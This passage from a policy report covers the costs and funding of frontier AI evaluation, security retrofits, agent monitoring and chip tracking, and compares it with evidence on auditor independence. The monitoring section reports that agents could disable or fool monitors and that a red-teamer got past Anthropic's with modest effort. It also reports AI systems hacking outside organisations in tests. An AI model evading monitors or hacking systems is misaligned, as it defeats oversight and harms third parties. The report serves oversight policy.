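The deleted announcement was one of several political interventions in CAISI's work during 2026. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

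In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop issuing public assessments of models while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Testing continued internally, but publication had still not resumed in November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials had also asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office.

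When the administration asked Congress for more money, NIST chose the number of published reports on frontier models as its measure of success. It promised eight reports in 2027 and twelve by 2029 with the extra $16 million, or four and five without it. Within months, the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing any such reports.

CAISI's appropriation did not fall during this period. The public lost the reports because of an order from officials, which a budget of $84 million would not have prevented. The order may have had good security reasons, since a detailed account of what a model can attack is useful to attackers, but outsiders can't easily judge. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that in November the administration declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement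 that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

It is harder to show that the upheaval or the small budget made CAISI's testing worse. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. That fits the difference in money and staff, but CAISI may have found flaws and reported them privately. Transformer's other example is about CAISI's influence. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government forced the model offline, and the results apparently had little effect on the decision.

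### Work that governments buy in

The EU has gone furthest in giving its evaluators legal power. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. Since August 2026, a company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many were lawyers and policy specialists, and it needs people who can test models to make much use of its right to access them.

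The office therefore buys expertise. In 2025 it put out a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The EU pays these contractors, so this is the regulator-funded model with private staff. It seems a sensible way to get scarce skills quickly, but the office needs to check what other work the contractors do, because developers often hire the same firms that can test frontier models.

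In February 2025, by contrast, the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, approved the data company Scale AI as an outside tester. Developers could choose to have Scale test their models and could share the results with the institute. Neither the institute nor Scale appears to have published who would pay for the tests. Developers most likely would, since they would decide whether to be tested, and in that case the government would be approving the evaluator but not funding it. Four months later Meta, itself a frontier developer, agreed to buy 49% of Scale, which shows that government approval doesn't guarantee an evaluator will stay independent of the industry.

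NIST's request for 2027 would also send money outside the federal government. Of the extra $16 million requested, about $5.1 million would go to pay and benefits in the first year, and about the same amount to research contracts and other outside services. IFP notes that other agencies could also buy evaluations from CAISI. Taxpayers would still be paying, but the agency buying the evaluation would decide what to test for.

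IFP also favours a bill to create a NIST Foundation, through which companies and philanthropists could support bodies such as CAISI. It wants the foundation to pay for extras like fellowships while Congress continues to fund the core work. But if developers could give to the foundation, CAISI would have a reason to please the companies it tests, which tax funding is mainly meant to prevent.

### The arguments over tax funding

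I think the best argument for funding evaluations with taxes is that some developers can't be made to pay. American officials, for example, want to know what Chinese models can do, but they have no practical way to charge the Chinese companies that make them.

Governments can also bring knowledge that private evaluators lack. The British institute recruits partly from the intelligence agencies and works with them on emerging threats. It recently found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had become much faster at a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The people who defend hospitals and power grids need this information even if the developers fix nothing.

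Public access to the results is a much weaker argument for tax funding than the others, though supporters often make it. CAISI publishes nothing at present, and the British institute publishes some of its research but keeps a lot of it for certain agencies and companies. METR, which donors fund, has a clearer right to publish its conclusions than CAISI has. A legislature that wants open results would have to require them, with an exception for dangerous details.

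Opponents can fairly object that taxpayers are improving a private product. The head of the British institute's attack team told The New York Times that companies use its findings to strengthen their systems. At the time, it was possible that one of those companies, Anthropic, would soon be worth $900 billion. The British public will also pay to investigate some of the failures. The October Budget included £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Charging developers a fee would answer this objection, but the NIST account that pays for CAISI is projected to receive no income from companies in 2027.

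Low pay is a more practical difficulty. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more in industry, and suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty". Some staff at the British institute have turned down packages worth millions. Short stays bring in people who know how frontier models work, but someone who expects to join a developer in two years has a reason not to offend it. Strict conflict-of-interest rules also make recruiting harder. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the British institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, and the company's value may since have risen more than 200-fold. Few people would make that sacrifice, and few candidates will remain if a past job at a developer also disqualifies them, as it apparently did Burns.

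Annual budgets are also slow. The administration prepared its $27 million request before Anthropic and OpenAI released the models that alarmed Washington in the spring of 2026. In November, after the new fiscal year had begun, ABC News still reported CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year. Britain's multi-year plan avoids some of this delay and lets the institute hire people knowing it can pay them next year.

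## What would evaluators, and the retrofits they call for, cost?

A team of six evaluators working inside a frontier developer would probably cost between $4 million and $14 million a year, including computing and the developer's own staff time. Anthropic spends that much on computing in a few hours. Retrofits could cost far more and are much harder to estimate. Most comparisons here use Anthropic's accounts, because it filed a public prospectus before selling shares in November 2026, while OpenAI filed confidentially.

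### Running the tests

Most published costs are for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. Older benchmarks asked a model questions and graded the answers. Agent benchmarks give the model a job, such as fixing a bug in a program, and let it work through many steps with software tools. Each step costs money because developers charge for the text their models read and write.

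The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests agents on equal terms and records the cost of each test. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) reported in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that they spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, or less than $2 an attempt, across nine models and nine benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used a slightly larger version of this dataset and found that the median cost of running one agent on eight of the benchmarks was about $800.

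Costs vary widely around that median. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one pass through GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, costs from $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500. Paying more doesn't reliably produce a better result. One agent scored 28.5% on GAIA for $2,828, while another scored 57.6% for $1,686. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities wants to see the best a model can do, so it may have to pay to test several set-ups.

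Evaluators also have to repeat tests, because agents' results vary from run to run. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when agents had to succeed consistently over eight runs. Running every test eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Researchers have found ways to make evaluations less expensive, but the savings are smallest for agents. Question-and-answer benchmarks can shrink 100- to 200-fold and still rank models in nearly the same order, while the best reduction for agent benchmarks is about 3.5-fold. *EarlyEval* (2026) found that one pass through a coding benchmark can cost more than $2,200, and it saves money by predicting how an attempt will end and stopping it early. These methods aim to preserve average scores and rankings, but a safety evaluator is often looking for a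 rare failure, which a smaller sample could easily miss.

The published prices are rough. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that costs shown on the leaderboard differed from standardised estimates by up to 11.7 times. Safety work can also involve harder tasks than the public benchmarks do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of four companies that used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. Some of the benchmark tasks would take a person weeks.

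Writing a test can cost much more than running it. METR's RE-Bench consists of seven research-engineering tasks, and running them all once costs $140 to $840 in chip time. To compare models with people, METR collected 71 attempts by human experts, each lasting up to eight hours. At $143 an hour, roughly the bottom of METR's current pay range, those attempts would cost up to $81,000. Tests also need replacing as models improve. METR's best-known measure, the length of task a model can complete, is close to its upper limit, and METR is working on a replacement.

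### A budget for six embedded evaluators

METR's team at Anthropic has six people, so the budget below assumes six evaluators. It adds one security engineer to protect the team's confidential material.

METR advertises pay of $286,000 to $503,000 a year for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. Even the bottom of that range is far above the $169,279 that the American government's centre plans to pay its better-paid new evaluation scientists. For a security engineer (*Platform Engineer, Application Security*), METR advertises $328,000 to $579,000. The low case uses the bottom of each range and the high case uses the top.

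METR's *Careers* page also lists health insurance, meals and matching pension contributions of up to 8% of salary. The low case adds 25% to salaries for benefits and payroll taxes. The high case adds 50%, to also cover part of the cost of the managers, lawyers and office staff who support the team.

In the low case, the team tests one model four times a year on eight benchmarks, at the $800 median cost. In the high case, it tests a model every month on seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks, at their highest published cost, plus PaperBench and MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions that costs about $5,500 to run. In both cases, the team repeats each test eight times.

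Evaluators also use AI models to write code and read through results. The low case assumes that each evaluator uses $600 worth a day, the average at OpenAI, over 250 working days. The high case assumes that two of the six evaluators use $7,000 worth a day.

The figures for secure equipment and the developer's staff time are guesses. For staff time, the low case assumes one full-time employee and the high case three, at the same pay and overheads as the evaluators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* credits the companies with putting effort into a process that had no established template, so the hours may fall with practice.

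| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries of six evaluators and a security engineer | 2.04 | 3.60 |
| Benefits and overheads | 0.51 | 1.80 |
| Running the tests | 0.03 | 2.15 |
| Evaluators' own use of AI models | 0.90 | 4.10 |
| Secure equipment and rooms | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Developer's staff time | 0.36 | 2.26 |
| Total | 3.94 | 14.41 |

METR says it could usefully spend around $5 million on each main line of work in 2026, which suggests that the low case is realistic. The budget leaves out the cost of writing large new tests. It also leaves out shares in the developer, which may be a big part of its employees' pay.

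METR accepts no fee. Donors fund most of its payroll, and a contract with the European AI Office covers a small part. If the developer provides everything else in the table, it still bears about 35% of the total cost in the low case and 63% in the high case.

Short projects are cheap. METR's three-week attacks on monitoring systems took one person at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. At the pay and overheads above, staff for such a project would cost $21,000 to $87,000. The study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took four researchers 11 weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). On the same basis, staff for that study would cost roughly $300,000 to $640,000.

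Putting a team of six evaluators at each of the five model developers that signed the White House accord would cost between $20 million and $72 million a year. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that six people are too few. Teams of 30 would cost between $99 million and $360 million a year. The developers could afford that, but 150 evaluators would be hard to find in a field of a few hundred people.

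### Making model weights harder to steal

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to strip out its safeguards. To protect the weights, a developer keeps them on fewer machines, limits which people and programs can reach those machines, and fixes weaknesses in the surrounding software. The cost depends heavily on which attackers the developer wants to stop. RAND has proposed security levels for model weights that range from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states, and a developer would have to choose a level before it could draw up a budget.

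Anthropic's recent work gives some idea of the scale of retrofits. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. It has already moved dozens of technical employees to security, alignment and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others.

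At METR's pay and overheads, 100 people would cost between $36 million and $75 million a year. This is probably too low for Anthropic, since the group includes some of its senior technical leaders, but only part of their work concerns weights. Anthropic already employed these people, so its payroll may not rise, but it loses the work they would otherwise have done on making models more capable.

Restricted clusters have a less visible cost. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes the company as saying it runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". If Anthropic restricts access to some of the machines, other teams can't use them as easily when they're idle. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of computing in the first half of 2026. At that rate, losing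 1% of the capacity would cost about $119 million a year, more than the 100 staff would.

Some of the work has to happen in buildings that Anthropic doesn't control. Anthropic gets computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. It also plans to lease capacity in data centres that other companies will run. A data centre's operator might have to vet its technicians or rebuild a hall, and its contract would determine whether it could charge Anthropic for the work. An operator that serves several AI developers could spread the cost among them.

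Dario Amodei has proposed a law that would require developers to assess their security before training a new frontier model and let regulators stop them if the risk was unacceptable. Because the duty would fall on the developer, a cloud provider would be in a strong position to ask the developer, as its customer, to pay for the retrofits.

### Watching and containing AI agents

A monitoring system usually uses a second AI model to read an agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning. The second model can raise an alarm or block an action. Containment restricts an agent's permissions and its access to the internet and passwords, which limits the damage it can do.

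METR's work shows why existing systems need changes. Its assessment of four developers found that their monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and that an agent could disable or fool them. The METR researcher at Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, got past the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. This suggests that monitoring an agent's reasoning as well as its actions would be a fairly simple fix, though it would require processing more text.

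The computing cost depends on which model does the monitoring. If a monitor costs a tenth as much to run as the agent and reads everything once, it adds roughly 10% to the bill. Some models are far cheaper than that. Hugging Face notes that Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. A very cheap monitor might add 1% or less, but it would probably miss more, especially if the agent was trying to deceive it.

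Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. At that rate, monitoring that added 1% would cost about $48 million a year, and monitoring that added 10% about $476 million. These figures are illustrations, since Anthropic already does some monitoring and not every customer uses agents. They also exclude agents that work inside Anthropic, the ones METR's exercise concerned.

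Some containment fixes, such as correcting a setting, are almost free. In August 2026 Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" after its model got onto the internet and hacked another company during a security test by the startup Irregular, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Checking thousands of settings and looking for past failures take longer. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs before announcing in July that its own systems had hacked three organisations.

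A developer pays to monitor the agents it uses itself, and initially pays to monitor the ones it sells. It could then raise its prices to recover the cost, although Anthropic could absorb much of it, since it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. A business that gives an agent access to its payroll or customer records would still have to pay to manage the agent's permissions, keep logs and have staff respond to alarms.

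### Checking where chips are

Location verification for advanced AI chips is the hardware change closest to becoming law in the United States. It is meant to stop chips from being smuggled to China, so it would not fix a fault that an evaluator found in a model. But it shows how a legislature might divide the cost of changing equipment that developers rely on.

The Chip Security Act is not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to put it in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the act had changed little.

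The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed 42 to 0 in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's flexible definition, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. The options include audits at the customer's site and signals from the chip itself. A company's written assurance about where its chips are could also count, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

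In one kind of location check, a server in a known place sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Most of the cost would come from writing secure software and running the servers, so the cost per chip would fall as more chips were checked. Inspections, however, take more staff time with each extra site or visit.

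The cheapest options are probably the weakest. An assurance costs little more than the paperwork, but a smuggler could lie. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits in the bill are "periodic" rather than random, which would give a dishonest customer time to move things before the inspectors came. Random visits would work better but would probably cost more, because inspectors couldn't plan their travel efficiently.

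The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's technical staff told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia never put this in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is good evidence that Nvidia doesn't regard the task as impossible, but it doesn't include a price.

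Chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD would presumably pay first, since they would have to secure their exports and report suspected smuggling. They could recover some of the cost by charging cloud providers more, and those providers might in turn raise prices for developers. Inspections would disrupt customers, and taxpayers would pay the Commerce Department's staff to write and enforce the rules.

Congress has tried to limit the burden on industry. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of the Chip Security Act doesn't force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown. It accepts some existing security practices and lets the commerce secretary waive requirements that would harm American competitiveness. If the Commerce Department accepts what companies already do, the act may cost them very little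 but also have little effect.

Chipmakers could also lose sales, because effective tracking would end some of the chip smuggling to China. The Justice Department has charged people with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips there, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The size of Nvidia's loss would depend on whether other customers were waiting to buy the same chips.

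### The price of waiting

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, so that the company could improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

Anthropic's computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which is about $430 million a week, or $2.6 billion over six weeks. The six-week delay would cost much less than that, because the computers don't stand idle. Even if all computing for training, research and internal use had stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would have wasted about $1.4 billion, based on its spending in the first half of the year. Anthropic says that customers want more computing than it can supply, so it may even earn extra revenue in the short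 term by selling them some of the spare capacity.

The bigger loss comes from releasing a better model six weeks late. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was running at about $46 billion a year. If the new model would raise revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would cost about $530 million in sales. The loss could be much higher if customers switched to a rival and stayed. It could be close to zero if Anthropic made up the time later, or if the security work prevented an expensive theft.

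Investors' reaction doesn't settle the matter. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. But index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, and in October the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". The post also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. That is a fair complaint, but a false statement in a prospectus could have serious legal consequences, so the delay was probably real.

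A six-week delay matters more for a company's lead over its rivals than for its yearly accounts. Amodei said that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. A developer that waits alone may therefore lose a large part of its lead. If a law made every American developer wait, each would lose much less to the others, and the remaining worry would be competition from abroad.

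### Compared with what developers spend on computing

The table compares the estimates above with Anthropic's computing bill, which ran at $22.4 billion a year in the second quarter. It leaves out location verification because chipmakers would be the first to pay for it.

| Cost | Amount | Share of Anthropic's yearly computing bill |
|---|---|---|
| Six embedded evaluators | $4–14 million a year | 0.02–0.06% |
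| 100 staff working on security and safety | $36–75 million a year | 0.2–0.3% |
| Restricted clusters that waste 1% of training, research and internal computing | $119 million a year | 0.5% |
| Monitoring that adds 1–10% to the cost of serving customers | $48–476 million a year | 0.2–2.1% |
| Six-week delay to a model that would raise revenue by 10% | $530 million, once | 2.4% |

The estimate for evaluators is the most reliable, because it starts from advertised salaries and measured test costs. The last three rows depend on percentages chosen for illustration. Anthropic could replace some of these guesses with actual figures, but it hasn't published what it pays Accenture, and its prospectus doesn't disclose what it spends on safety research, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Filing*.

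A smaller developer would find the same team much harder to afford. For a company that spent $100 million a year on computing, six embedded evaluators would cost the equivalent of 4% to 14% of that. It might reasonably prefer a three-week review, or a share in a team that worked for several companies.

For the largest developers, delaying a release so that evaluators can test the model can cost more than the evaluators do. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra, but 20 are often necessary. For a developer with Anthropic's revenue, delaying a release by another 16 working days would cost about $280 million, again assuming the model would raise revenue by 10%. This is nearly 20 times the high estimate for a year of embedded evaluation. A developer therefore has much more reason to resist a long test before release than to resist paying the testers. Embedded evaluators can do a lot of their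 work during training, so they could save the developer more than they cost.

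## Do reviewers go easier on the company that pays them?

They often do, judging by studies of pollution auditors and credit-rating agencies. But in most of these cases the company also chose its reviewer, and the hope of being hired again may matter more than who pays the current fee. Public funding doesn't always prevent leniency. Managers at the American aviation regulator gave way to Boeing even though the government paid them.

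### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants that could cause heavy pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and report to both the plant and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports, and no auditor could work for the same plant for more than three consecutive years.

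By 2009 the plants, the auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost around 40,000. So many auditors must have skipped some of the measurements and invented the numbers.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in and around the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system for two years, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

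Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. The researchers had raised a central pool of money, which paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work plus a small profit. Engineers from local colleges then rechecked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

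Near the end of the trial, the engineers also rechecked some plants under the old system, whose auditors weren't expecting it. These auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found that 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in the narrow band. Auditors who made up readings seem to have preferred ones that passed without looking too good.

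Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly passed about 29% of readings under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

One obvious worry is that more honest auditors volunteered for the new system. But 15 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when it worked under the new system. (A stricter comparison, which measured each firm against the engineers' readings, pointed the same way but was too imprecise to settle the matter.)

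The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's enforcement probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when a reading was above ten times the limit. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme ones shrinks the effect by a third to a half, though the researchers had good reasons to think the readings were real.

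### What the trial can't separate

The trial changed who chose the auditors, who paid them, how much they were paid, who checked their work and, later, how their pay depended on accuracy. To measure only the effect of who paid, the researchers would have needed a group of plants that still chose their own auditors while the pool paid. They didn't have enough plants to test each change separately.

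They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If the pool paid auditors but plants still chose them, an auditor known for leniency would still get the most work. If auditors were assigned at random but nobody rechecked their readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and make up the numbers, or take a bribe from the plant. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, even an honest auditor would have to skip some of the work.

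The reward for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the reward made auditors more truthful, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump. Higher income alone probably doesn't explain the results, because audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra money in both.

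In 2015 Gujarat's regulator, which had watched the trial closely, extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the draw. This took away the companies' power to choose their auditors, though the plants still pay for the audits at a fixed price, according to J-PAL.

India adopted random assignment nationally in August 2025, in rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025). The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. They also bar auditors from checking their own earlier work and let the government debar those who falsify or conceal data. But one clause mentions audits assigned by a project's owner, which seems to conflict with random assignment. Auditors also have the right to enter a site and take samples only when a public body assigned them. Law and Other Things' *The Environment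 Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### Italy changed who chooses and left pay alone

Italian municipalities must have professional auditors check their budgets. Mayors used to choose the auditors in practice, because a mayor controls a majority on the council that appointed them. In 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced this system with a random draw. Each municipality switched when its auditor's three-year term ended. National rules already kept auditors' pay within narrow limits, which the reform did not change.

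*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared municipalities that had switched to randomly drawn auditors with others that were still waiting to switch. Those that had switched increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly by collecting more property tax, not by cutting spending.

Before the reform, some auditors had close ties to the places they audited. 31% lived in the municipality they audited, 57% got a second term, and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. All three figures fell to about 1% or less. The improvement was also larger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for a second, which is consistent with auditors trying to please the mayor who could reappoint them.

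This is the best evidence that choice matters even when payment stays the same, but it has two weaknesses. Vannutelli measured the state of the budgets, not the accuracy of the audit reports, and these auditors advise municipalities as well as checking them. The draw also attracted almost 14,000 newcomers, who account for most of the effect in small municipalities. However, larger municipalities also improved, even though they could only draw people who had done the job before.

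Some of those constrained by the reform disliked it, and in December 2019 large municipalities won back the power to choose the head of their audit committee.

### What happened when bond issuers started paying

Bond ratings provide the opposite test, in which the payer changed and the reviewer stayed the same. A rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA for the safest bonds down to C or D. Rating agencies used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and S&P followed in July 1974.

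Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if S&P had moved one bond in five up by a full category. This reduced the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving $51,000 a year in 1974, which implies a bond worth about $51 million.

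A stronger economy can't easily explain the rise, because it should have lifted Moody's ratings of the same bonds as well. Jiang and colleagues also found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had decided that it had been too strict and moved to Moody's scale, most of its ratings should have risen.

Better information could also explain the pattern. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, a study of the same period, points out that a contract between an agency and an issuer should help private information reach the agency. An issuer with good news that the public doesn't know would be keen to share it, and its rating could then rise legitimately. This might be most common among issuers with the most to gain. A conflict of interest still fits the pattern better, because an accurate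 agency should also have learned some bad news, but both explanations can be partly true.

### Later evidence on ratings and company audits

Some later studies support the suspicion. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but didn't default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for those companies' bonds than is usual for bonds with those ratings.

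Treasury & Risk (2011) described a study of Moody's ratings by academics at three American universities. Countries and cities paid about half as much as issuers of riskier debt, and got harsher ratings. Over 30 years, no country with an A rating defaulted, while 1.8% of A-rated corporate bonds did, along with 27.2% of A-rated securities backed by mortgages and other loans. The same rating clearly meant different levels of risk for different customers. But favouritism may explain only part of the 27.2% figure, because an agency with no conflict of interest could also have used a bad model of the housing market.

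Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies that charge issuers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors, and concluded that neither way of paying produces better ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. This doesn't really contradict the finding about 1974, since agencies also differ in their staff, data and methods. It does suggest that a good agency with a conflict of interest can produce better ratings than a weaker agency without one.

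Payers other than the company also have preferences. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that paid more interest. Some investors must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so they would like high ratings on bonds that pay well. Changing the payer may therefore replace one bias with another. Donors who fear AI, or governments that want a national champion, could influence evaluators in the same way, though perhaps less directly than a developer could.

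Conflicts of interest in company audits are well documented, but there is less evidence on how to reduce them. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a body to oversee auditors and restricted what else they could sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Duflo and colleagues note that Congress didn't adopt this. The law required only the individual partners in charge of an audit to rotate. Vannutelli cites research that limits on auditors' tenure have had little effect because so few firms can audit a large company.

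### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

In aircraft certification, some of the reviewers are the company's own employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve a new airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers in the United States, but it delegates part of this work to manufacturers under a programme that Congress mandated. According to AirInsight, Boeing's authorised representatives are employees with permission to check on the FAA's behalf that systems and designs meet the agency's requirements. Boeing pays their salaries and can affect their careers.

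Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor set off new software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft, published in September 2020, blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its secrecy, and weak oversight by the FAA.

The committee found several cases in which representatives failed to tell the FAA things that could have made the aircraft safer. According to Business Jet Traveler, one raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but didn't pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing didn't change the design adequately. In a Boeing survey that year, which a whistleblower gave to the committee, 39% of the representatives who answered reported undue pressure.

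Some of the secrecy was legal. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator to respond when the software activated by mistake, although federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to tell its customers or the FAA, but the committee thought the law should have required it to.

Who paid the representatives doesn't explain all of this. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reported that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The government, not Boeing, paid both the managers and the experts, but the managers still wanted to help the company keep to its schedule.

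In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Large manufacturers still pay the employees who act for the FAA, but the FAA must now approve each of them and give them advisers from its own staff. A manager who interferes with their work can be fined. The act also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and limits what the FAA can delegate when a design has new safety-critical features.

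A later report from the Senate Commerce Committee described an engineer who had to prepare engines to pass tests and also conduct those tests for the FAA. At the time, the FAA was investigating continued undue pressure at Boeing. In 2024 an expert panel set up by the act found that Boeing's reorganisation of the programme had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through salary and furlough decisions.

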